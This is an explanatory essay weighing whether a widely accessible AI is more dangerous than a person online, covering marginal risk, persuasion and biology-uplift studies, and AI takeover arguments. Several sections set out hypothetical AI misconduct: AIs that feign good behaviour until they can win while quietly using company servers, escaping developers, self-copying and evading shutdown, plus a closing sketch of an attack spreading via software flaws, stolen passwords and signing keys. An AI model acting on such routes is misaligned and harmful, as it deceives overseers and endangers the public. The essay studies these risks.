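# Is a Widely Accessible AI More Dangerous Than a Person with Internet Access?

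## What is being compared

AI systems can now browse websites, send email and buy things for the people who use them, and more than a billion people ask them questions every week. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much danger this adds. The one-more-user argument holds that an AI on the internet is one more user among billions, some of whom already lie, steal and spread propaganda, so its arrival changes little. The related other-sources argument holds that people who talk to an AI also hear from friends, newspapers, doctors and search engines, which limit what the AI can make them believe. Opponents reply that a capable AI could be more persuasive than any person, write faster, and run as a large number of copies at once.

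The debate involves AI chatbots, which people consult by conversation, and AI agents. Agents act by themselves over many steps, for example by browsing, posting, sending messages or running code. A single product can include both, as OpenAI's ChatGPT now does.

ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026, or 76 per cent of the world's population. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that over 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If each weekly user is a separate person, roughly one internet user in five uses ChatGPT in a given week.

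### What a person can do online, and what an agent can do

A person with a computer and an internet connection can write to almost anyone, publish, send and receive money, hire strangers, and run programs on rented machines. They can use all of these abilities for fraud and sabotage as well as ordinary business. The limits on a malicious person are mostly mundane. Their time is limited, few people have the skill to break into a bank's computers, and a large campaign costs money. Banks, platforms, employers and the police can often work out who did what. Many plans also need other people, who may refuse, talk or make mistakes.

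Those who worry most about AI start by assuming a very capable system. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* supposes an AI that has no body but can do whatever a human working remotely from a computer could do. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, also compares AI to a remote worker or a hacker. Both describe systems more capable than the agents now on sale.

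Those agents are narrower, though they can do much of what is on the list. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, which can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. Each dot has its own cloud computer and, with permission, can sign in to websites using stored passwords. According to Mediasat, the user confirms every payment. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Agents of this kind are fairly closely supervised. The sceptics and their opponents are arguing about an agent that is not, and in 2026 some agents did act outside the limits their developers had set.

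Time is the human limit that constrains an agent least. A dot can operate around the clock, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), champion debaters and AI systems argued with members of the public by text. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words, while the AI systems began replying in under a second and averaged 294 words. Researchers call this rate of producing text throughput. The other person's reading speed limits the AI's advantage within one conversation, but not across many simultaneous conversations.

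Skill is harder to compare. A person learns each trade separately, usually over years, whereas every copy of a model starts with the same abilities and gaps. If a model could hack well, every copy would have that skill, which a good hacker could not simply transfer to a thousand accomplices.

Money limits agents, because somebody has to pay for the computing power they use at every step. At first, OpenAI sold dots only with its $100-a-month plan, and the head of ChatGPT's consumer business called their abilities "compute-heavy". The cost is falling. Forlini reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, one of its newer models does the more challenging everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of the model it used before, and dots now come with a $20 plan. An agent with no paying user would still have to earn its computing power, steal it or persuade someone to supply it.

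Fear of prison or disgrace restrains people who care about their freedom and reputation, but it is far from clear that anything comparable restrains an AI agent. The law can still hold the agent's operator responsible, if the operator can be identified. The operator can also switch the agent off, a vulnerability no person has. Users of dots can follow tasks in progress and stop them, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Cold Takes acknowledges that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for hostile AIs, but expects that a large population of them would find servers out of their opponents' reach, for instance by recruiting human allies who would rent property in their own names. The post calls this part speculative.

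Like a person, an agent is limited by its need for helpers, and more so because it has no hands. *If Anyone Builds It* lists paying, blackmailing, tricking and simply asking people as ways to get help, and compares the agent to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison. The comparison also fits in a way the book does not stress, since people can use all of these methods too and often get caught when they do.

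### Three roles for a widely accessible AI

"Accessible" can mean that an AI has access to the internet or that the public has access to the AI. Members of the public may want the AI's advice or its help with a crime. The AI can therefore have three roles, as internet user, adviser, or accomplice, and each calls for a different comparison.

As an independent agent, the AI has its own online account and uses it to post, write to people and pay them without a human directing each step. The obvious comparison is with another user, and the one-more-user argument applies to this role. Whether the argument succeeds depends on how closely such agents match ordinary users in ability and number.

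As an adviser, the AI answers people who come to it, so it doesn't need to seek out strangers and win their attention. Comparing it with a person on the internet hardly makes sense in this role, because no private individual hears from a billion people a week. A search engine or a national broadcaster is a closer comparison. ChatGPT already does part of a search engine's work. *OpenAI*, Kantrowitz's interview with the head of ChatGPT's consumer product, puts ChatGPT's search-like queries at roughly one-fifth of Google's volume, with health and finance among the subjects people ask about. Users can also ask elsewhere, which might limit the adviser; this is the other-sources argument.

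When the AI is a tool, its user is someone who has already decided to do harm. The number of such people stays the same, and the comparison is between what one of them can do with the AI and what the same person could do with a search engine and ordinary software.

A system can move from one role to another. A dot that haggles over an internet bill is its user's tool, though an honest one. If it began to pursue a purpose its user had not given it, it would be an independent agent, even though its software and passwords were the same.

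Evidence about one role often turns up in arguments about another. For example, a finding that chatbots tell a would-be poisoner little more than a web search would is evidence about AI as a tool. It doesn't show what an agent might do unprompted, or how far an adviser might shift its users' opinions. Cold Takes sets human misuse aside to ask what AIs could do if they acted together against people, while *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) studies misuse and leaves out AI takeover. Their conclusions sound opposed, but both could be true because they concern different risks.

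### Marginal risk

The sceptical case relies on marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues brought the idea to the debate over open models, which are AI models that anyone can download and run. They define marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technologies such as web search.

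Suppose 1,000 fraudsters cheat 10,000 people a year. A chatbot then comes out, every fraudster uses it to write messages, and the next year they cheat 10,400 people. AI played a part in all 10,400 frauds, but if nothing else changed, the marginal risk is the 400 additional frauds. If banks also use the chatbot to spot suspicious transfers and prevent 300 of the frauds, the marginal risk falls to 100.

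The result also depends on the baseline. If a rival chatbot was already available and would have raised the count to 10,350 by itself, the new one adds only 50 before the banks respond. A developer can therefore describe each release as adding little to the one before, even as the total rises.

The same country illustrates the one-more-user argument. If an AI agent cheats people on its own account, at the rate of one average fraudster, it adds ten victims to the existing 10,000, a rise of 0.1 per cent. If it runs as 1,000 copies, each as successful as a human fraudster, it doubles the total. The first increase looks small because billions of people are already online, but that number is no evidence of whether the agent will act like one fraudster or a thousand.

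Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk: specify the threat and who would carry it out, establish how much of that harm already occurs, establish what defences exist, gather evidence of what the new models add, judge how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They then applied the steps themselves to two risks. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because the models let people without any skill do what had once taken practice with an image editor. Both judgements date from early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected such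 judgements to change as models improved. The one on software flaws in particular should not be applied to current systems.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it merely repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, but finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with that baseline. It adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because users can later remove a downloadable model's safety training. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for harms that somebody has already thought of. This limit matters more for agents that act by themselves than for AI used as a tool, where the crimes are mostly old ones.

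### How to read a persuasion experiment

Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI can change people's minds, and the best evidence comes from randomised experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a typical one. Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with either an AI or a human who argued for the statement. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the statement again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI, without any attempt at persuasion.

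Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversations, so a gap between them afterwards must come from the conversations or from chance. The control group accounts for changes unrelated to persuasion. People give slightly different answers when asked twice, and talking to a machine for 15 minutes may itself have some effect. If the control group finishes with an average agreement of 52 and the group that heard the arguments finishes with 57, the persuasive effect is 5 percentage points. Researchers can use the first rating to correct for small chance differences between the groups.

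In this experiment, untrained persuaders whom the researchers recruited online had an average effect of 4.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 6.1. This is an average over all listeners, not the percentage who changed sides, and it could arise because most people moved a little or because a few moved a long way.

When the outcome is an action, percentage points measure a share of people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a control group that had discussed a neutral topic with an AI. That is about 13 more signatures for every 100 participants. It would be a mistake to call this effect almost three times as large as the 4.7-point one, which is a distance along a scale. Neither kind of result predicts the other.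 In the same experiments, how much participants learned was closely correlated with how far their attitudes moved, but not with what they did. Studies of advice use yet another measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two.

These experiments measure persuasion only once a person is already listening. The software pairs each participant with a persuader, and no one else in the chat argues the other side. On the open internet, an agent would first have to get a stranger to reply, and the stranger could then ask somebody else.

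## The case that an AI online is one more user among billions

Sceptics give several independent reasons for thinking that an AI online adds little danger. They differ mainly in how capable the AI can be before they fail. Some hold only if the AI is roughly a match for a person, while others, their proponents say, hold even for an AI that beats people at most intellectual work.

### Intelligence is already plentiful

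The simplest argument is that general intelligence is already common. If it means the ability to learn almost any task, more than eight billion people have it, and most of them are online. Much of this intelligence goes unused. Many capable people cannot find work, and many others earn a few dollars an hour in jobs that require little thought. If intelligence were scarce, employers would bid up wages. Nobody expects a few million extra births to transform or endanger the world, so a sceptic may fairly ask why a few million AIs should.

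On this view, equipment and energy limit what people can do more than intelligence does. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster and they would have no more energy to use. They could improve their machines, but Vinding puts the efficiency of most machines and energy technology at 15 to 40 per cent of the physical maximum, which leaves room for only one or two doublings. They could also build more machines, but they would have to start with the equipment and energy already available.

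Vinding's example is about economic growth, which has different requirements from causing harm. Fraud, for instance, doesn't depend on more efficient turbines. If everyone woke up with an IQ of 200, software would have the same flaws as the day before, but far more people would be able to find them.

The wage comparison also has a weakness, because the price of an average mind is a poor guide to the price of a rare one. Someone who can break into a bank's network costs much more than a few dollars an hour. So the argument works if an AI supplies about what one more ordinary person would, at about the same cost. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence, Grace (2022) treats the amount of thinking AI adds as an open empirical question. Grace writes that all AI systems together probably could not take over the world if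 they were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million present-day human civilisations. It also matters how much of that thinking serves the AI's own ends, since most of it may go into the work people wanted done.

### Power comes from other people

A second argument is that even if an AI were cleverer than any person, that would not make it powerful. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought from across the ocean. Bob can do more because he can use the discoveries of everyone who came before him, and he has banks and the internet to help him deal with strangers.

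If that is where human power comes from, an AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be able to invent weapons somewhat better than humanity's, because no single person invented those. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. Barak and Edelman argue similarly in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and had more to build on, and he need not have been more intelligent.

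Both pieces also consider how much intelligence helps people within the same society. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of domination. Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 above, yet the chief executives earned about three times as much. Mayors, at 0.6, earned slightly more than doctors. Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs involving long-range decisions about many people reward something besides test-taking ability.

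Their figures also help the other side, because the average score among chief executives rises with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. That range is also a narrow basis for predicting how a machine far outside it would perform. Grace anticipates this objection and answers that people differ from one another more than the objection implies. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale, while the gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800.

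The journalist Timothy Lee applied the argument to an AI with a definite plan. He wrote in his newsletter, Understanding AI, that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. In the comments, he responded to the suggestion in Cold Takes that AIs could build enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. Lee supposed that the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. He argued that it would still need a permit for its first large factory, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Some of the people it hired would realise they were building killer robots and tell the government. If it built on an uninhabited island instead, it would first need a port, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of light weapons, but not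 the heavy equipment a global war requires. Lee conceded that a superintelligent AI might think of something he could not.

One reader objected that an AI would not need factories or willing accomplices if it could take over systems people already obey. Staff in an Amazon warehouse pack what the software tells them to pack, so a rogue AI in control of the software could send what it liked to any address. Someone, apparently Lee, replied that the examples were interesting but did not see how they led to taking over the world. The reader answered that an AI that merely pushed countries closer to nuclear war would be bad enough. This seems right, and it limits Lee's argument. Permits and suspicious recruits are serious obstacles to raising an army, but much smaller obstacles to fraud, blackmail or sabotage.

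Another exchange on the same page concerns the European conquest of North America, which is sometimes cited as a case of a more advanced group overwhelming a less advanced one. A commenter replied that the Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they met, but had arrived with cannons and muskets. Without these, they would have needed decades to make metal tools from scratch. An AI that reaches the internet has no such weapons when it arrives, but it enters a society that sells almost everything online.

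This second argument therefore depends less on the AI's limitations than on people's caution. Grace points out that a person's power depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and that people may refuse to do any of this for an AI. An AI's earnings would probably go to its owners, and employers might prefer a person with good software to an AI whose motives nobody can check. Lee similarly concluded that people should keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. Since Grace wrote in 2022, however, people have begun to give AI agents some of what this argument depends on them withholding, including their passwords.

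Grace is also more worried than a list of counterarguments might suggest. In one future Grace imagines, nobody pays the AIs and most people distrust them, but they are so persuasive that people might hand them power anyway. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would be better than humans at drawing on written knowledge and at coordinating, which are great advantages on this account of power. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely.

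### People will have AI too

Most comparisons of an AI with a person assume the person has no tools. Grace objects that people's tools keep improving. An AI agent that made art would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator.

Barak and Edelman build their whole case on this point, though they expect AI to surpass current human performance in fields such as software engineering, hacking and marketing over the next few decades. They divide work into two kinds. Short-term work yields a product that others can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term work means choosing a strategy whose merit may not be clear for years, as the head of a company or a country must. They think nearly all of AI's power will come from short-term systems, which people can own and direct.

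An AI with long-term plans of its own would therefore face people assisted by AIs that were superb engineers and advisers. To win, it would have to be much better at strategy than they were, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it could be. Large societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that small differences grow until prediction fails. Past a certain horizon, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence helps very little. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff and the other run entirely by AI, and see no strong reason to expect the second to win.

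But the limit on prediction applies to plans that run for years. A break-in or a fraud may take an afternoon, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at such short tasks. They have to rely on better defence against short attacks. They suggest, for example, that people with AI tools could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves as specified. Grace similarly argues that someone making one large decision has time to consult a tool, so an AI agent has little advantage over them. The agent's advantage is greatest in rapid dealings with people and in situations that change quickly, which make up much of what an agent would do online.

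The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from competition between organisations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post by one of his critics, reproduces his argument at length. Hanson says that a large organisation is already a kind of superintelligence compared with an individual, and that people keep such organisations tolerable largely because the organisations compete with each other. He expects future AI ventures to compete too. Now and then one would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but if each were only a small part of the world, humanity as a whole would do fine. He holds this view even though he accepts that people would be slower and less competent than the AIs, and expects AI to speed up economic growth enormously.

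According to Hanson, one AI could overpower everyone only if it went very quickly from a tiny share of the world's power to more than all the rest combined. It would also have to keep its rivals from copying the discovery that made this possible, manage its own vast internal workings, and have goals of its own that its owners had failed to notice. The critic replies that a superintelligent AI could create a separate economy and would easily coordinate itself. In the comments, someone who is evidently Hanson answers that the AI becomes superintelligent only after its sudden growth, so its superintelligence cannot explain why nobody noticed or stopped the growth in its early stages. Another commenter thought it was explanation enough that developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and no mechanism to halt training when a model acquired them.

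Hanson's argument and Barak and Edelman's both hold only if the leading AI stays close to the others in capability and the people it might harm have and use comparable AI. A bank's security department probably will, but a pensioner may not, although her email provider can filter some of her messages.

### Somebody would have done it already

Another argument is that thieves, terrorists and hostile governments have had internet access for decades, and nobody has destroyed a country or seized control of the world with internet access alone. If such an attack were possible, somebody would have carried it out by now, so there is none for an AI to find.

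In a broad version of this argument, Grace says that an AI rapidly destroying the world seems unlikely at first sight, because nothing has ever done so. Hanson also notes that no tiny part of the world has ever suddenly exterminated the rest. A reader commenting on a later article in Understanding AI applied the same reasoning to money. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed testing an AI by asking it to turn $100,000 into $1 million. The reader thought no such opportunities would be left, because businesspeople with similar AI would already have taken them.

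Taken alone, thirty years of widespread internet use without a catastrophic attack of this kind would be weak evidence against any annual risk below about one in ten. Even if the chance of an attack were 9.5 per cent every year, thirty years would pass without one about one time in twenty. But divided among, say, two billion users, an annual risk below one in ten comes to an average of less than one chance in 20 billion per user. If the AI is a typical user, adding it barely changes the total risk.

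The argument depends mostly on that "if". A sceptic can strengthen the argument by comparing the AI with the most dangerous users instead of typical ones. Some governments employ large teams of skilled hackers, and they have not ended civilisation either. The record of human users so far would then apply to the AI unless it surpassed those teams.

Perhaps nobody has done it because it is impossible, because the people who had the skill did not want to or feared the consequences, or because no person has ever had all the necessary skills at once. *The Bullseye Framework*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a version of the last explanation. It argues that a would-be conqueror would have to be close to the best at research, engineering, running large organisations and several other things, and that since hardly any human could manage that, an AI is very unlikely to manage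 it either. But if people have failed because none of them had this combination of skills, their failures reveal little about what an AI that had it could do. Human careers are also poor evidence about whether AI abilities will be as uneven as human ones, because a person has time to master only a few trades.

The argument is useful because the other side has to be specific to answer it. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, posted by people who took the danger seriously, asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer might gain control of substantial physical resources, using technology that ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years. A sceptic can ask of each suggestion why no person has done it. The best answers will name something the AI has and people lack, such as speed or a large number of copies. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* tries to give such an answer. It assumes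 no great breakthroughs in technology and an AI no better at manipulation than the best human con artist, but still finds plenty of risk in an AI with fast reactions, a perfect memory and superior planning.

### The other-sources argument

The arguments so far are mostly about an AI that acts, whereas the other-sources argument is about one that people listen to. Numbering its steps makes them easier to examine.

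1. A person who hears from the AI about some question also hears from other sources.
2. The person discounts each source, moving only part of the way toward what it says.
3. The sources disagree, and in particular the others do not repeat the AI's errors.
4. Therefore no single source, including the AI, moves the person far.

The first three premises are empirical, and whether each is true may depend on the person and the topic. A premise might hold for vaccines but not for a neighbour's quarrel, for example. The fourth step follows only with a further empirical assumption about how people combine what they hear.

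The usual assumption is that people take a weighted average of the views available to them, with the weights adding up to 1. If the AI has weight *w* and its message changes by *d* points on an opinion scale while no other source changes, the person's opinion changes by *w* × *d*. With ten equally trusted sources, *w* is 0.1, so an AI that shifts its message by 50 points moves the person by 5. If four of the other nine sources copy the AI's shift, the person moves by 25 points. The person also moves by 25 points if nobody copies the AI but they consult only the AI and give it as much weight as their own earlier view. Premises 1 and 3 matter as much as premise 2, although discussions of gullibility tend to concentrate on premise 2.

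Commenters on *Understanding AI* have defended several of the premises. One wrote that any AI trying to persuade people would compete with AIs that people had directed to persuade them of something else, and that platforms already filter spam and scams. The commenter also doubted that even the strongest argument could persuade a stranger who does not want to listen. Someone who appears to be Lee replied that people are most open to persuasion by those they trust, and that talking in person works better than telephoning, which works better than text. An AI "starts off with no friends" and cannot meet anyone, so it would be at a huge disadvantage.

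Barak and Edelman also doubt that a great advantage in intelligence helps much with persuasion. They write that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows this. People do get bones away from dogs, though, often by offering something better. Grace imagines a future in which advertisements become much better, but the public soon develops much better "immune responses" to them.

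Lee's point about friends applies better to an unknown agent writing to strangers than to a chatbot that people already choose to consult. He may be right to rank text below speech, but researchers have since directly measured how well AI persuades people by text, and their results are better evidence than his ranking.

The other-sources argument can hold even if an AI is cleverer than its listeners, but it fails if the AI is so persuasive that people stop giving weight to anyone else, or if it speaks to the same person through many seemingly unrelated accounts. Its conclusion is also only about individuals. If an AI moved each of a hundred million voters by a single point in the same direction, no one would have moved far, but a close election might turn out differently.

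### "It is all on the internet already"

A related claim is that AI adds almost no risk as a tool for finding information. The argument is that AI models learned much of what they know from the internet, so a person who wants to do something dangerous could find the same information with a search engine.

Researchers have tested this most directly in a laboratory. By early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into practical work. To find out, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet,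 including search engines and videos, but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received objectives but no instructions, and worked without human help on five tasks that could have both beneficial and harmful uses. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks.

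Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the sequence, against five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a model that combined evidence from all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, as well as a benefit that would worry many people.

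The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 chatbots could make a competent laboratory worker out of almost anyone, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues reported that biosecurity and virology experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had also been too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 per cent on average. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further through the procedures, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

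Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The claim is much weaker for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The information may well have been online in both studies, but finding it, judging it and applying it to a particular problem took skill, and the AI supplied much more of that skill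 for computer tasks than for laboratory work.

Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than novices did using them. An agent working by itself would not be held back by a novice, but it would still have nobody to do the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. No laboratory trial of the same kind appears to have been published with models from 2026. The comparison is also becoming harder to make because search engines now show AI summaries by default, which the researchers had to block to create a group with "only the internet".

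## The case that a capable AI is not one more user

People who reject the one-more-user argument can agree that one more person online changes nothing, but they claim that a capable AI would not resemble one more person. It could think faster than people, run many copies of itself, coordinate those copies more closely than people coordinate with each other, have skills no person has, and be more persuasive. Writers often group these advantages under "superintelligence", but an AI could have some without the others.

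### Speed

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A year of human thinking would take it about five weeks at the low end and less than four days at the high end. He adds that the physical world or other software may respond too slowly for the AI to make full use of this speed.

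People respond slowly too. Suppose a fraud takes 10 hours of research and writing, plus 90 hours of waiting for victims and banks to reply. An AI that works 100 times as fast does its part in six minutes, but the fraud still takes just over 90 hours. The AI gains more by preparing other frauds while it waits. It could prepare 900 in those 90 hours, while a person who never slept could prepare nine. So when an AI deals with people, its speed mostly lets it do the work of many people. In a break-in, where much of the activity is between computers, speed shortens the attack itself and gives human defenders less time to notice it.

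### Number of copies

Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes, from 2022, tries to do without any superhuman ability. He supposes that around 2036 somebody builds a system that can do more or less the same intellectual work as a person. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so the developer could use the same amount of computing to run a great many copies. He uses three figures:

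- Training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations.
- Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
- The world has about 5 billion people of working age, which is 65 per cent of 7.9 billion.

Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 317 million years, of running time. The computing used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That number of copies equals 6 per cent of the working-age population (Karnofsky gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent) and is more than 100 times the number of people in the United States armed forces, including reserves.

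The two computing figures are assumptions that Karnofsky adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which gives a method for estimating the computing such a system would need. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times what Cotra expected to be available in 2036. The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the two figures. If each copy took ten times as much computing to run, there would be 32 million copies, or 0.6 per cent of the working-age population. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his, though at a later date.

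*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* (If Anyone Builds It) estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. Karnofsky's figure is 1,500 times as large. Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five million copies, for example, would do as much thinking as 50 million to 500 million people, which is close to Karnofsky's result. The two men are not entirely independent sources, because Karnofsky is married to the president of Amodei's company, Anthropic, as he mentions in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

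In that interview Karnofsky said that the whole case for extreme concern could be made with an AI that never became smarter than a human. But he means an AI as capable as the most capable humans, and the post mentions scientists, software engineers and financial traders. That standard partly answers the point that intelligence is already plentiful and cheap, since nobody has hundreds of millions of first-rate programmers available. It also means that his argument would not work for an AI only as able as an average person.

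The calculation assumes that whoever trained the system runs the copies. An AI agent that had escaped its developer would not have the developer's computers, so Karnofsky describes two ways it might still come to matter. In the first, companies run huge numbers of AIs for profit, and the AIs behave well until they have a real chance of winning. Until then, some of them might appear to be doing their work while using the company's servers for their own ends. In the second, people keep AI scarce, which leaves plenty of computing power for a single AI to acquire. It breaks into a few servers, makes a few copies of itself, finds human allies and earns money to rent more servers.

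The second route works only if each copy earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a copy costs $100 a week and earns $110. If the AI spends every surplus dollar on more copies, ten copies become 10,000 in about 17 months. If a copy earns only $90, the population shrinks until none are left. A small difference in ability could therefore make a large difference in the number of copies, though growth would slow as they competed for work and servers.

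Karnofsky also asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about them, and so should worry about a large population of AIs without bodies. The comparison helps remove distractions, because nobody would dismiss these people for being far away or merely human. But they are more frightening than the billions of people already online mainly because they all want the same thing. Karnofsky assumes the same of the AIs, and leaves the question of why they would cooperate against humanity to other posts.

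### Coordination

Human conspiracies fail because members quarrel, talk to outsiders or change their minds. Copies of one AI could have the same aims and think in similar ways. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues that this similarity and their speed should let them cooperate far better than any company or government, and that even companies and governments cooperate well enough to exist. He adds that even if copies cooperated badly, one very fast AI could supervise hundreds of human employees at once, as if giving each its full attention.

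Karnofsky says little about how AIs would coordinate, except to suggest they could open email accounts and write to each other. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that the AIs now running in data centres do not all work together, although companies do run groups of agents in parallel.

Copies of a model start out the same, but thousands of them may be working for different users under different instructions, so they do not necessarily share a purpose. Their similarity is also a weakness. A trick that fools one copy may fool them all, and a bank that learns to recognise one copy's frauds has a good chance of recognising the rest, whereas a thousand human fraudsters would make different mistakes.

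### Skill

The older and better-known argument assumes an AI with abilities far beyond any person's. Cold Takes summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which an AI could improve its own design, break into software across the world, make money quickly, invent cheap and overwhelming weapons, and plan well enough to avoid any action that humans might detect and stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely much more on this kind of ability than on numbers. They say they put little weight on comparing AIs to a population, because they doubt that one running copy will ever be much like one person. If numbers do turn out to matter, they expect little delay between when a million copies could take over and when a million copies exist. Getting a computer to do something at all is usually the hard part, they argue, and doing it on a vast scale soon follows.

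Yudkowsky and Soares also reply to the argument that power comes from society and its accumulated equipment. An AI could use the computers, factories and DNA-synthesis laboratories that people have already built. If Anyone Builds It argues that weak software limits today's robots more than weak hardware does, so a clever enough AI could make good use of existing robots, and companies might voluntarily put it in charge of them. They suggest that the AI might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory. That would take extraordinary skill on the AI's part, since most novices in the laboratory trial failed even with AI advice, good equipment and no need for secrecy.

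Breaking into computers doesn't require a physical body. A commenter on *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* described how such an attack might spread. The AI starts with a published software flaw and tries it on as many computers as it can reach. It searches each computer it captures for passwords and details of other flaws. Eventually it captures a programmer's computer at a large software company, finds the keys the company uses to certify its updates, and sends every customer an update that gives the AI control of their computers.

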